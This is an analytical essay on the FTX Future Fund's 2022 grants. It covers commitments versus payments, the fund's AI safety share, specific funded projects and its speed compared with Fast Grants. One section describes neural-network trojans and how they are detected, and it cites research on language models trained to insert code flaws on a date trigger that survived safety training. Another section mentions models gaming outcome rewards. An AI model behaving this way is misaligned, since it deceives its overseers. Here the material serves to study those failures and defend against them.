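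Nobody can say exactly how much of this money supported AI safety, because a conference or a discussion site serves many causes at once and any way of dividing its costs among them is somewhat arbitrary. If, for illustration, a quarter of the $36 million for Longview, the Centre for Effective Altruism, Atlas and Lightcone supported AI safety, the AI total would rise from $20 million to $29 million, or 22% of the money.

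The fund also listed each grant under a single area, so its accounts leave out part of what some projects covered. A $1 million regrant to the Federation of American Scientists paid for work on both high-skilled immigration and AI policy. ALTER, an Israeli group, received $320,000 for work on AI safety and pandemic risk.

The label can overstate AI safety work as well. Ought's research assistant was a general product for people who read scientific papers. The fund argued that the same methods might help humans supervise AI systems, and someone who doubts this would subtract Ought's $5 million from the AI safety total.

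### The grants missing from the public lists

Outsiders mostly had to rely on the fund's website, which showed far fewer awards than the accounts. The July copy of the site lists 112 awards worth about $91 million, while the June figures in the accounts show 262 awards worth $132 million.

Most of the missing awards were small, and only 13 of the 110 regrants below $50,000 appear in the lists. But large awards account for most of the missing money. The accounts have 41 awards of at least $500,000, while the lists have 29. The other dozen, half of them regrants and half from the open call or the staff, would have been worth about $33 million. These numbers are approximate because the lists may include a few awards made after the accounts closed in mid-June.

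About 32 of the published awards were mainly for AI, judging by their descriptions, and they total $12.4 million. In its June accounts, the fund counted some 44 more awards as AI, worth nearly $8 million, that it had not published. These include the staff-led award of about $5 million, since the only published AI award of that size was Ought's, which was a regrant. A quarter of the AI money in the June accounts was that single award, whose recipient the fund had not yet named.

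Some of these gaps had ordinary causes. The fund updated its website only once a quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*, and the list had grown to about 200 recipients by November, when another update was due.

On August 31, the FTX Future Fund's website listed a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities, to help launch new ones in health security. The grant later disappeared from the site. A reader asked about this in the comments on the fund's launch post but does not seem to have got an answer.

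The recipient may have turned the money down, since at least two others did. MITRE, a research organisation that works for the American government, decided not to finalise a $485,000 grant for research on bioweapons and asked the fund to remove it from its website. Someone may also have made a mistake. The same reader had noticed that an award to Michael Robkin, for protective equipment, appeared on the full list but not under either the open call or the staff-led grants. The June update mentions Robkin's award as one of the open call's successes, so the website was probably missing a tag.

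### $100 million, $132 million or $160 million?

Published totals for the fund's grants vary considerably, mostly depending on the date of the figure, whether it counts promises or payments, and whether it includes grants the fund never listed.

The **$132 million** figure covers commitments up to mid-June, including unpublished ones. The team also had about $25 million in grants that it was likely to make soon. Together these total $157 million, close to the **$160 million** that the fund said it had awarded by September 1, as Fortune reported. If most of the pending grants went through, the fund made few other grants over the summer. It had passed its minimum target of $100 million for the year within four months, but was far short of the $1 billion it had described as possible.

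The Wall Street Journal also reported that the fund had committed more than $160 million to over 110 nonprofits as of the end of September, according to Lokmat Times' *FTX seeks to recover donations made by exchange and Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023). There were fewer recipients than the 262 awards, probably because many awards went to individuals.

The figure of about $100 million has several possible origins. The fund had planned to give away at least that much in 2022 and had set aside a similar amount for regrantors. The awards on its website also came to roughly this sum. When Smith (2022), in *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants*, asked whether the archived lists were complete, a commenter replied that they were and came to around $100 million. Four hours later the commenter corrected the total to $132,745,920, without saying how they had calculated it. If they added up the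 late October and early November lists that Smith had linked, the close match with the June accounts is a coincidence, because those lists would have included awards from the summer and omitted many of the small regrants.

Some larger totals cover more than the Future Fund. *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (Gamboa, 2022) reports that the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits said they had donated $190 million to numerous causes. The roughly $500 million that went into Anthropic was not a Future Fund grant and should not be included in any of these totals.

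### How much did the fund actually pay?

No complete public record of the fund's payments seems to exist. According to a New York Times story in the Khaleej Times, the FTX Foundation said in October 2022 that it had given away $140 million, including $90 million through the Future Fund. The story added that it was unclear how much of this money had reached recipients. The fund had already reported $160 million in commitments by then, so the $90 million probably refers to payments rather than commitments.

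A person familiar with the matter gave Bloomberg the other figure, saying that about $90 million of the fund's promises would never be paid. If both figures are right, the fund had committed about $180 million by the end and paid half of it. This is plausible, since the fund kept making grants for two months after its commitments reached $160 million. If commitments had stayed at $160 million and $90 million went unpaid, the fund would have paid about $70 million, or 44%.

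Both $90 million figures are weakly sourced, one to the foundation's own publicity and the other to someone Bloomberg did not name. They are consistent enough to make "about half" a reasonable guess, but not much more than a guess.

A gap this large is not surprising for a fund that was less than nine months old. Some of its grants covered two or three years, and funders often pay those in instalments. For example, the recipient of a three-year, $900,000 grant with equal annual payments would have had $300,000 by November. One-off payments could also take time. 1Day Sooner, a pandemic preparedness nonprofit, was on the public list in July with $350,000 and received the money in August.

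The commitments also included offers that nobody had accepted. In July, the fund offered Our World in Data $7.5 million. Our World in Data declined the money after vetting the donor, but would not say what its concerns were. Fortune still listed the offer among the fund's notable pledges in November. The fund made its offer to MITRE in May, so the June accounts probably counted that too.

Effective Ventures, one of the largest recipients and the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism and Giving What We Can, later returned $26,786,503 to the FTX bankruptcy estate. According to its *EV updates*, this was everything it had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. The public lists from July show only $14.6 million for the Centre and Giving What We Can. The rest may have been for other projects under the same parent, or from parts of the foundation other than the Future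 Fund.

Recipients who kept their grants had reason to worry. 1Day Sooner had received an earlier grant of $25,000 from North Dimension, a company that turned out to be one of the more than 130 entities in the FTX bankruptcy. 1Day Sooner had already spent that grant, but it had not spent any of the $350,000 and had no immediate plans to.

### How the AI money compared with the rest of the field

The 2023 version of *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* provides the best available comparison for 2022. It used the grant databases of the main funders linked to effective altruism, and counted work on risks from advanced AI but not on subjects such as privacy and fairness.

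| Funder | AI safety grants in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73M |
| Future Fund, to August | $32M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5M |

On these figures, the Future Fund provided about 27% of the total from the four funders, or 19% using the fund's own figure of $20 million up to June. Either way, it became the second-largest of the four within months, ahead of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had been making grants since 2019 and whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

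The $32 million figure may overstate the growth in AI grants. The fund's total commitments grew by only about $28 million between mid-June and September 1, so a rise in AI grants from $20 million to $32 million would have made up more than two-fifths of that increase. Before then, AI had received 15% of the money. The fund may have shifted towards AI over the summer, but it is at least as likely that the overview counted some grants as AI safety that the fund had put under other areas.

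These figures are also commitments rather than payments. If the fund paid half of what it committed in AI grants, as it may have done with its grants overall, it gave the field between $10 million and $16 million. That would still be more than either of the two smaller funders gave. Open Philanthropy's total includes multi-year grants too, but it continued to operate and could pay the later instalments.

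The two largest funders, Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, gave similar shares of their grants to AI safety in 2022, even though Open Philanthropy also spent heavily on global health and farm animals. Berger reported that Open Philanthropy recommended more than $650 million of grants across all its causes that year, so about 11% went to AI safety, compared with 15% at the Future Fund.

AI companies were another large source of support for the field. The overview estimated that the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture cost about $32 million a year, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. This figure is based on a guess at how many safety researchers each company had, with their salaries roughly doubled to allow for other expenses. The Future Fund's AI commitments were therefore about as large as the four companies' safety staff budgets combined, which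 reflects the small size of those teams as much as the size of the commitments.

The fund's contribution to AI safety was very large compared with earlier spending in the field, but modest compared with later spending. The Centre for Effective Altruism had estimated the whole field's spending at $9 million in 2017, less than half of what the Future Fund committed to AI in its first four months. An updated count in the comments on *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* put the total for 2024 at $111.2 million. Manifund expects about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving in 2026, around 30 times the higher estimate of the Future Fund's AI total. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution alone was as large as everything the Future Fund had committed by September 2022.

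## Which AI safety work did it pay for, and what came of it?

Apart from two awards of about $5 million each, the Future Fund's AI money paid for university research, a survey, several contests, a summer course, and dozens of students and people changing careers. The results of a few projects are public. Ought's research assistant Elicit is now a widely used commercial product, campaigners quoted AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, and 63 students finished the summer course. For most of the other grants, the public record gives little more than an amount and a purpose.

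By mid-June 2022, Beckstead and colleagues counted 60 AI awards from regrantors, 15 from the open call and one from the fund's staff. The public lists from July name the recipients of nearly all the open-call money for AI but only about 20 of the AI regrants, worth $7.5 million of the $11 million total.

### The staff's one AI award

The most likely recipient of the staff's $5 million is the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks. FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to the center in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The payments ran from May to September, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. The largest published award for the center's work was $490,000 for its summer course, which leaves about $6 million unexplained.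 A $5 million award from the staff would fit the sum and the dates, but this is only an inference. Some of the money may have come from other parts of Bankman-Fried's business or foundation.

In October 2023, the managers who ran FTX in bankruptcy asked the court for a subpoena to get the center's contracts and payment records, saying the center had rejected their requests.

By then the center was well known for a one-sentence statement, published in May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It is hard to say how much the money contributed. Several million dollars probably helped a young organisation hire people, but a statement costs little to write and its effect depends mostly on who signs it.

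### Ought and the supervision of reasoning

Ought was a research nonprofit that used language models to help people reason. A regrantor recommended $5 million for its work on Elicit, an assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers. The fund counted this as AI safety because Ought was trying to show that people could supervise an AI system by checking how it reaches an answer.

Developers often train AI systems on outcomes, which means they measure how well the system's output did and adjust the system to score better. Suppose a developer wants a system that can tell doctors whether a drug works, and rewards the answers that doctors rate highly. The system may learn to sound confident, because confident answers get better ratings. A developer who supervises the process would instead split the task into steps that a person can inspect, such as finding the trials, checking whether each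 used a placebo, extracting the size of the effect and combining the results.

Ought (2022) gave two reasons for supervising the process AI systems follow rather than the outcomes they produce. It lets the systems work on long-term problems where nobody can measure the outcome in time to learn from it, and it gives them no outcome measure to game. Real systems can mix the two approaches. For example, an AI might be limited to actions that look sensible to people in advance, with a black-box predictor of long-term results choosing among them.

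The approach has a drawback, because errors accumulate over a chain of steps. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right only 60% of the time (0.95^10). If a reviewer catches and corrects half the errors at each step, the figure rises to 78%. Process supervision therefore needs steps that are easy to check and people with time to check them.

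In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Ought's researchers described how to build such a chain. They started with a simple program that gave the model the whole task, and compared its answers with reference answers. They then used a visual tool to find the step that had gone wrong, split it into smaller steps or fixed it another way, and repeated the process. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% on describing the placebo in a clinical trial, from 53% to 70% on judging how well participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on answering questions about natural language processing papers.

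The researchers explained that the smaller steps mostly helped the model use long texts effectively. Later models handle long texts far better without help, so some of this advantage has probably disappeared. The safety benefit would remain if people could still find mistakes more easily in separate steps.

OpenAI later tested the idea on mathematics. Its researchers had a model write many solutions to each problem, then trained two other models to pick the best one, using feedback on final answers for one model and feedback on every step for the other. The model trained on every step picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the model trained on final answers. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* stresses that feedback on every step did better "even when judged by outcomes". This is a fairly demanding test because final answers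 in mathematics are easy to check, which should favour training on final answers.

Supervising the process is harder when the checker needs expertise. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of computer chip design, where anyone can reward a design for using less power but only an expert can judge each layout decision. A reader of Ought's essay raised a related doubt, finding it plausible that people should spend their limited time on specifying the desired outcome better.

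AI companies have since relied heavily on rewarding outcomes. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, learned to reason mainly from rewards for correct final answers, and its developers reported little success with rewarding individual steps. Alignment researchers still work on the idea, and since 2025 have also called it MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", according to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*. In MONA, an overseer rewards each action based on its likely consequences. The AI system gets no reward for what happens later, so training gives it less incentive to learn a long plan that the overseer doesn't understand.

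The Future Fund deserves little credit for this line of research. Ought wrote that its essay contained almost no new ideas, and it mainly credited Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and the researcher Jon Uesato. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, cited the essay but said he got the idea mainly from Christiano. Ought published the essay in early April 2022, when most regrantors had only just received their budgets. The grant could still have supported the experiments that followed.

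### What became of Elicit

In 2023 Elicit left Ought and became a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purposes include a public benefit as well as profit. It raised $9 million from investors, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Elicit reported that more than 200,000 researchers were using it every month. Ought kept a stake in the company and thought the separation made financial sense partly because of the stake's value, according to Data Phoenix's *Elicit becomes a public benefit corporation after raising $9M in seed funding*.

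In autumn 2026, Elicit advertised that more than 5 million researchers trusted it, and that it searched 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials. The 5 million is not comparable with the earlier user figure, which counted people active in a month. The product also does more on its own now. In September 2026, *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) described a feature that lets Elicit's research agent look for new evidence every day or week, update a summary and report what has changed.

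Outside tests support a more modest view of Elicit's quality. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of research on such tools, more of what Elicit finds is relevant (higher precision) than in the searches for completed evidence reviews, but it misses more of the relevant studies (lower sensitivity). Its results have also varied when people repeated a search, and its accuracy in extracting data varies enough that people should check it. Elicit links its statements to sentences in the sources, which makes checking easier and is close to what Ought originally wanted.

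The grant to Ought was probably the fund's most successful in AI by commercial standards. Its value for AI safety is less clear. Ought hoped to show, by building a useful product, that process supervision could compete, but the companies building the most capable models have mostly chosen other approaches. Elicit could also make safety researchers more productive, though it does the same for other researchers, including those who make AI more capable.

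### Asking AI researchers what they expect

AI Impacts, the research group Katja Grace co-founded, received a regrant of up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey and publish the results. The original survey led to a widely cited paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and repeating it could show how opinions had changed.

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts wrote to about 4,270 people who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. It asked some people how likely machines were to outperform humans at every task within a given number of years, and asked others how many years it would take to reach a given probability. Asking for a probability tends to produce later forecasts. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2059, two years earlier than in the 2016 survey.

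The answers about risk attracted more attention. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and 48% of respondents put it at 10% or more. About 69% thought society should put more effort into AI safety research, up from 49% in 2016.

Answers to two other questions show how unsteady such estimates are. AI Impacts asked one group how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. It asked another group how likely the same outcome was to happen because humans could not control AI, and the median answer was 10%. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is just one way for the first to happen. The difference could be due to chance, since the groups were different and fairly small, or a specific story may seem more probable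 because it is easier to imagine.

In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two technology critics, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, opened a New York Times essay with the 10% figure. They wrote that half of those surveyed had given a chance of 10% or more, but AI Impacts had put that question to only part of its sample. The views of the 83% who didn't respond are also unknown. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to take the survey, or people who find such worries silly may have wanted to say so.

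The survey was still good value if it cost $250,000. It gave a rough answer to a question that people had argued about from anecdotes, and AI Impacts could repeat it. The much larger survey of late 2023 used many of the same questions, so researchers could compare its forecast dates with those from 2022, which the later paper rounds up to 2060. Because the 2022 survey repeated an existing design, another funder would have found it easy to support.

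### Hidden triggers in neural networks

Regrantors gave $50,000 for prizes in the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a neural network. For example, an attacker could add a small coloured square to a few photographs of stop signs, label them "speed limit", and mix them into the training data. The trained network still recognises ordinary stop signs, so it passes the usual tests, but it misreads any stop sign that has the square on it.

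The developer can't find the trigger by trying every possibility. A patch of three by three grey pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take 256^9 forms, or about 5 × 10^21, and it could be anywhere in the picture. One method is to search, for each label, for the smallest change that makes the network give that label to almost every picture. The change usually has to be large, so if a tiny one is enough for "speed limit" and for no other label, it is probably a trigger. Another method is to train a second network to tell clean networks from tampered ones, using many examples of each.

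The organisers gave competitors many trained networks, some with trojans, and scored how well each competitor identified the tampered ones. In other parts of the contest, people tried to work out what the trigger was or to build trojans that were harder to detect. Building harder trojans was important because a detector that only catches careless attackers is of little use.

The contest is relevant to AI safety because a deceptively aligned AI would also behave badly only under certain conditions. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained language models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. The analogy is limited because an attacker picks a simple trigger, whereas a misaligned AI might respond to something as vague as whether anyone seems to be watching.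 The contest's organisers had moved on to language models by its 2023 edition.

A smaller regrant of $30,000 paid for three prizes at a workshop of the European Conference on Computer Vision. The prizes were for the best papers on adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberately altered inputs), with a preference for work relevant to long-term threats. Nobody seems to have traced any effect on later research. A prize can hardly improve a paper that is already written. An annual prize might attract people to the subject, but the fund closed before it could offer the prizes again.

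The fund also supported two larger contests. One, the Inverse Scaling Prize, received a $250,000 regrant to reward people for finding tasks that larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Such tasks are rare, since larger models are usually better at nearly everything. In one winning task, models had to end a famous saying with an unexpected word. Larger models had memorised the saying more firmly and were more likely to ignore the instruction. The organisers chose 11 winners but thought none deserved a first or second prize. Google researchers then tried the 11 tasks on a much bigger model and found that performance kept getting worse on only four. The contest was useful partly because it undermined the idea that these failures grow steadily with model size.

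The other contest, MineRL BASALT, received $155,000. Competitors trained AI systems to do tasks in the video game Minecraft that nobody can write an exact scoring rule for, such as building a house that suits its village. Human judges compared videos of the attempts. The contest is a small version of the alignment problem, because the designer can recognise good work but can't define it.

### Professors and independent projects

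The Future Fund awarded its largest known open-call grant for AI, $1.5 million, to Cornell University for the mathematician Lionel Levine. Levine, known for his work in probability and combinatorics, was to use it to work on alignment theory with his students and collaborators. Neither he nor the fund seems to have published what the group did with the money or how much of it Cornell had received by November 2022.

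Universities received about three-quarters of the publicly listed open-call money for AI. The table shows the other published AI awards of $100,000 or more, including regrants.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anca Dragan, UC Berkeley | $800,000 | Teaching AI systems what people value, in a way that carries over to new situations |
| Sergey Levine, UC Berkeley | $600,000 | Whether language models trained by trial and error might deceive or manipulate people |
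| Olle Häggström, Chalmers | $380,000 | Research, policy work and teaching on risks from AI |
| Gabriel Recchia, Cambridge | $380,000 | Training language models to point out flaws in other models' arguments |
| ALTER | $320,000 | Bringing academics into work on AI safety and pandemics |
| AI Safety Camp | $290,000 | Directors' salaries and a camp for new researchers |
| Daniel Brown, University of Utah | $280,000 | Efficient tests of whether an AI system shares a person's values |
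| Modeling Transformative AI Risks | $272,000 | A numerical model of how AI risks and remedies fit together |
| Peter Hrosso | $230,000 | Training language models to forecast like a prediction market |
| AI Safety Support | $200,000 | Coaching and events for alignment researchers |
| ALTER, a second award | $200,000 | A mathematician to work with the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy |
| Claudia Shi, Columbia | $100,000 | Research assistants for a doctoral student |
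| Siddharth Hiregowdara | $100,000 | Introductory teaching materials |
| Prometheus Science Bowl | $100,000 | A student competition on getting AI systems to reveal what they know |

Several of these people have since published on the same subjects, but their papers are difficult to connect to particular grants. A laboratory pools money from many sources, and a professor with $600,000 more may start a new project or free other money for an existing one. Dragan later led AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, which is better evidence that the fund could recognise a strong researcher than that its money made a difference.

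Apart Research, which runs weekend research contests on AI safety, is a partial exception. It started with a $95,000 Future Fund regrant and was still running three years later. In June 2025 it was asking for money to keep going, and a regrantor at Manifund gave $100,000.

### The summer course

The ML Safety Scholars program received up to $490,000 to teach undergraduates machine learning and AI safety online. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* described it as preparation for research in the field. The program was free, and students received $4,500 for nine weeks of work.

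The course covered the basics of machine learning, then deep learning, then safety, and ended with an optional project. Students wrote programs, summarised research papers and attended discussions. The lectures were already online or about to be, so the grant mainly provided stipends, teaching assistants and deadlines, which matter because people often abandon online courses.

More than 450 people applied to ML Safety Scholars, and just over 100 got in. Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. If the program spent the whole grant, each graduate cost about $7,800. Many students had assumed the announced workload of 30 to 40 hours a week was exaggerated. The organisers suspected 19 students of plagiarism, and at least two seemed to have enrolled only for the money.

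Women were much more likely to drop out than men. Their estimated odds of dropping out were 5.5 times as high, with an 80% confidence interval from 2.6 to 12, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Woodside thought he should have offered extensions more readily and followed up with students who were falling behind.

The graduates liked the course. In a survey, 44 of the 63 said it had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made them think the problem less important. Most said they would not have taken part without the stipend. But graduates had to complete the survey to get their final payment, and the survey left out the least satisfied participants, the two-fifths who dropped out. Woodside regretted including too few arguments against worrying about AI, and said he would now add Grace's.

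Among students who graduated, grades had no significant relation to whether they had previously taken machine learning courses or an AI safety reading group. This suggests that beginners with the time and ability to finish could do as well as the others, but it doesn't show that preparation is useless, since the result excludes students who didn't graduate.

The course's value depended mainly on whether the students later did useful research. The organisers planned to ask them in the spring of 2023 but do not seem to have published the results. Comparing the students with applicants who narrowly missed a place would have shown more about the course's effect, since people who apply for a ten-week course on AI safety are fairly likely to work on it anyway.

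### Students and people changing careers

By mid-June 2022, the fund had made more than 30 grants to help people develop their skills or change careers. The grants ranged from $1,450 to $175,000, and the largest went to the biosecurity researcher Braden Leach. The students' summer stipends were near the bottom of this range.

Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for three months of research on AI safety, and Andi Peng received $42,600 for four months of salary and computing time. Kwa later joined METR and was a lead author of its 2025 study, which reported that the length of software tasks AI models can complete had doubled about every seven months. The study measured length by how long a task takes a skilled person. Peng worked on training Claude at Anthropic and then co-founded humans&, an AI company that raised $480 million in January 2026.

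At least two others from the same list stayed in the field. Aaron Scher, who received $28,500 for a summer in Berkeley, later worked on AI governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Aidan O'Gara, who received $46,000 as an undergraduate, wrote a 2023 review of deception by AI systems with Hendrycks and others.

These recipients have had good careers given the size of their grants, and regrantors evidently chose able people. But able people who already want to work on AI safety usually find a way to do it. A few months' pay might have brought Kwa into the field, sped up his career by a few months, or made no difference. The fund also published very few of its small grants, so the recipients who can be identified may be better known than the rest.

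### Who should get the credit?

Christiano's Alignment Research Center received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation in 2022. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* attributes the grant to the Future Fund. The center had spent little of the money when FTX failed. It decided that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and set it aside, as it explained in *Funding from FTX*. With another funder available, it returned the grant in 2024, less its legal and administrative costs.

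In November 2022, Open Philanthropy gave the center the same amount, $1.25 million, which it described as general support over two years. The fund's grant therefore paid for almost no research, and the center was not without the money for long. The grant could still have been useful if FTX had survived, because Open Philanthropy might then have given the center less or spent the money on something else.

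Credit is hard to divide when several funders support the same project. Suppose two funders each give $50,000 to a project that needs $100,000. If the project would have failed without either grant, each funder can truthfully claim to have caused all of it, and their claims add up to 200%. If either funder would have paid the whole amount, neither made a difference, and the claims add up to zero. The summer course was somewhere between these two cases. The Future Fund paid for the program, but the Long-Term Future Fund, a separate and older grantmaker, supported Woodside for the first half, and the Center for AI Safety employed him for the second.

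FTX's bankruptcy complicates this further because recipients returned some of the money. By 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them, according to the *FTX Examiner Report*. That total covers donations from all of FTX, not just AI grants. Many people and groups with grants below $50,000 also received letters asking for repayment. An organisation that did the work and then returned the money in effect paid for that work from its own or other donors' funds.

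### New people or insiders?

The fund can be seen as drawing new people into AI safety or as mostly giving money to people effective altruists already knew. Which view fits better depends partly on whether one counts dollars or grants.

The second view is closer to how the money was spent. Ought had been receiving grants from Open Philanthropy for years. If the staff's award did go to the Center for AI Safety, then the two largest recipients, which together received half the money, were both run by people already working on the problem. Most of the promising applications to the open call also came from insiders, and Levine was the only exception in alignment that the team named.

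People at the start of their careers received a much larger share of the grants than of the money. Many of the new people the Future Fund team saw entering its fields did so through grants of less than $50,000.

Many of these beginners had already come across the movement, though. Before the summer course, 90% of its graduates had had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, 66% had read a book on AI safety, and 29% had completed a reading group on it. This is unsurprising, because the organisers had advertised mainly on the movement's websites and through its local groups.

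Someone who has read a book is still far from able to do research. Half of the course's graduates were in their first or second year at university, and those students were the most likely to say that it had made them feel suited to the work. A lack of time, money or confidence was probably holding them back, and the fund could supply all three. The fund was much less successful at reaching people who had never considered the subject. Reaching them would have required advertising elsewhere, or more regrantors who knew people like Levine.

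## How did its speed compare with Fast Grants and with slower funders?

The Future Fund usually decided on grants within days or a couple of weeks, while other longtermist funders typically took one to three months. It was about as fast as Fast Grants, a Covid-19 research program that began in 2020 and gave away more than $50 million. No independent study seems to show whether speed led either of them to choose worse projects.

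### Fast Grants

In March 2020, leading virologists were waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing government grants on Covid. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, typically takes 200 to 600 days to decide on an application. The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, agreed on an alternative in a five-minute phone call (Stiffman, 2023, *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist…*). They launched Fast Grants with Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at the University of California, Berkeley, on April 8, about ten days after having the idea.

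The founders of Fast Grants described how it worked in the online magazine Future in 2021. The application form took less than 30 minutes to complete, and the program aimed to decide within 48 hours and send the money a few days later. Only scientists who ran their own research groups and were already working on Covid could apply. The founders expected a few hundred applications at most, but 4,000 arrived within a week.

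Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, assessed the applications. At least three read each funded application, but they didn't have to agree. The founders worried more about missing important work than about looking silly, so they wanted projects that one or two reviewers strongly supported. At the NIH, 10 to 20 people typically review a successful application, and consensus matters a lot.

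Within eight days of launching, Fast Grants had made 40 awards worth about $7 million and turned down nearly 4,000 applications, according to Marginal Revolution's *Fast Grants, a project of Emergent Ventures against Covid-19, status update* (2020). Later rounds took up to two weeks, often because reviewers had to check earlier results. In total, Fast Grants received more than 6,000 applications and made more than 260 grants of $10,000 to $500,000. It funded about 4% of applications, the same share as the Future Fund's open call. Its average grant was roughly $190,000, close to the Future Fund's average regrant.

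Each reviewer worked for perhaps 20 to 40 hours in total, or four to eight minutes per application. They could work this quickly partly because universities had already vetted the applicants by hiring them and giving them laboratories. The Future Fund let anyone apply to its open call, so its staff had less prior vetting to rely on. In the regranting program, the regrantor did some of this vetting before the staff saw a proposal.

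The founders of Fast Grants later surveyed its recipients. Of those who replied, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. These answers came from people with good reason to be grateful, and the founders thought most recipients might have found the money eventually. They conceded that Fast Grants had not changed the timeline for vaccines, which mattered most, but their best guess was that it had sped up some quite important work by about six months.

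The same scientists also described their ordinary funding:

- 57% spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications.
- 78% would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing money freely.
- 62% would work outside their usual field.
- 44% would pursue more hypotheses that others thought unlikely.

Only the first of these answers is about slow or laborious applications. The others are about restrictions on how scientists spend the money, which a funder could loosen without deciding any faster. Fast Grants decided quickly and also let recipients switch to any other Covid research, so we can't tell from its results how much of the benefit came from speed.

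### The link through Emergent Ventures

Fast Grants was an offshoot of Emergent Ventures, a grant program Cowen started in 2018 at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Mercatus Center (2018) announced Emergent Ventures with $1 million from the Thiel Foundation and said it was for people with "highly scalable" ideas for improving society. In Mercatus Center's *Mercatus’ Emergent Ventures Launches Fast Grants to Fight COVID-19*, Cowen said Fast Grants would apply Emergent Ventures' rapid review to Covid. Emergent Ventures already had systems for making quick grants, which helped keep the centre's overhead on Fast Grants below 3%.

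Goldman (2025) reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner won an Emergent Ventures grant at 17 and that Cowen called him an "economics prodigy". A few years later he was helping to run the Future Fund, which shared Emergent Ventures' short forms, quick answers and willingness to back unknown individuals. The Future Fund's phrase "massively scalable" also echoes the 2018 announcement of Emergent Ventures. But Beckstead and colleagues did not mention Emergent Ventures or Fast Grants in their June update, so it is uncertain how much they borrowed deliberately.

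Emergent Ventures is still running, and the winners in Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 59th cohort* (2026) include at least three people aged 15 or 16. Cowen publishes a line or so about each winner. In *Will FTX Fund publish results from their first round*, a reader asked the Future Fund to publish at least as much, citing Cowen's summaries as a model. The fund published such descriptions for fewer than half of its awards.

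### How the funders worked in 2022

Beckstead described the Future Fund's work as "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's, so the two funders would probably have liked many of the same projects. For those projects, the main difference was how soon the money came. If Open Philanthropy would have funded a project three months later, the Future Fund's grant let it start three months sooner.

The table compares the two with Fast Grants and with two smaller longtermist funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Open Philanthropy time comes from a slightly later application form for its longtermist grants.

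| Funder | Time to decide | Who reviewed proposals | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants (2020) | 48 hours at first, then up to two weeks | At least three reviewers for each funded application | Recipients who agreed to appear |
| Future Fund, regrants | Usually within 72 hours | A regrantor, then staff looking for risks | Short descriptions of some awards |
| Future Fund, open call | About two weeks for most | A first reviewer, then staff and advisers for stronger applications | Short descriptions of some awards |
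| Long-Term Future Fund | Median of 29 days | Usually one manager, plus a second person checking | Database entries for most grants |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main rounds | Two or three months | A panel of recommenders | Recipients and amounts |
| Open Philanthropy | Up to three months for most | Its own grantmaking staff | Recipients, amounts and purposes |

The Long-Term Future Fund made 263 grants worth $9.1 million in the year to March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by its departing chair (Bergal, 2023). The Future Fund made 262 awards, worth more than 14 times as much, in its first three and a half months. Its four staff committed an average of $33 million each in that time, with help from more than 100 regrantors and many outside advisers. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers mostly worked 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund alongside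 other jobs, and EA Funds, which housed it, had one full-time employee.

The managers could still have read applications carefully. If five of them had each worked six hours a week, they would have had nearly two hours for each of the year's 878 applications, at least 13 times as long as the reviewers at Fast Grants had. Applications probably spent most of the 29-day wait in a queue. Bergal had to assign them, track deadlines and provide the second opinion on many grants, and she described herself as a bottleneck.

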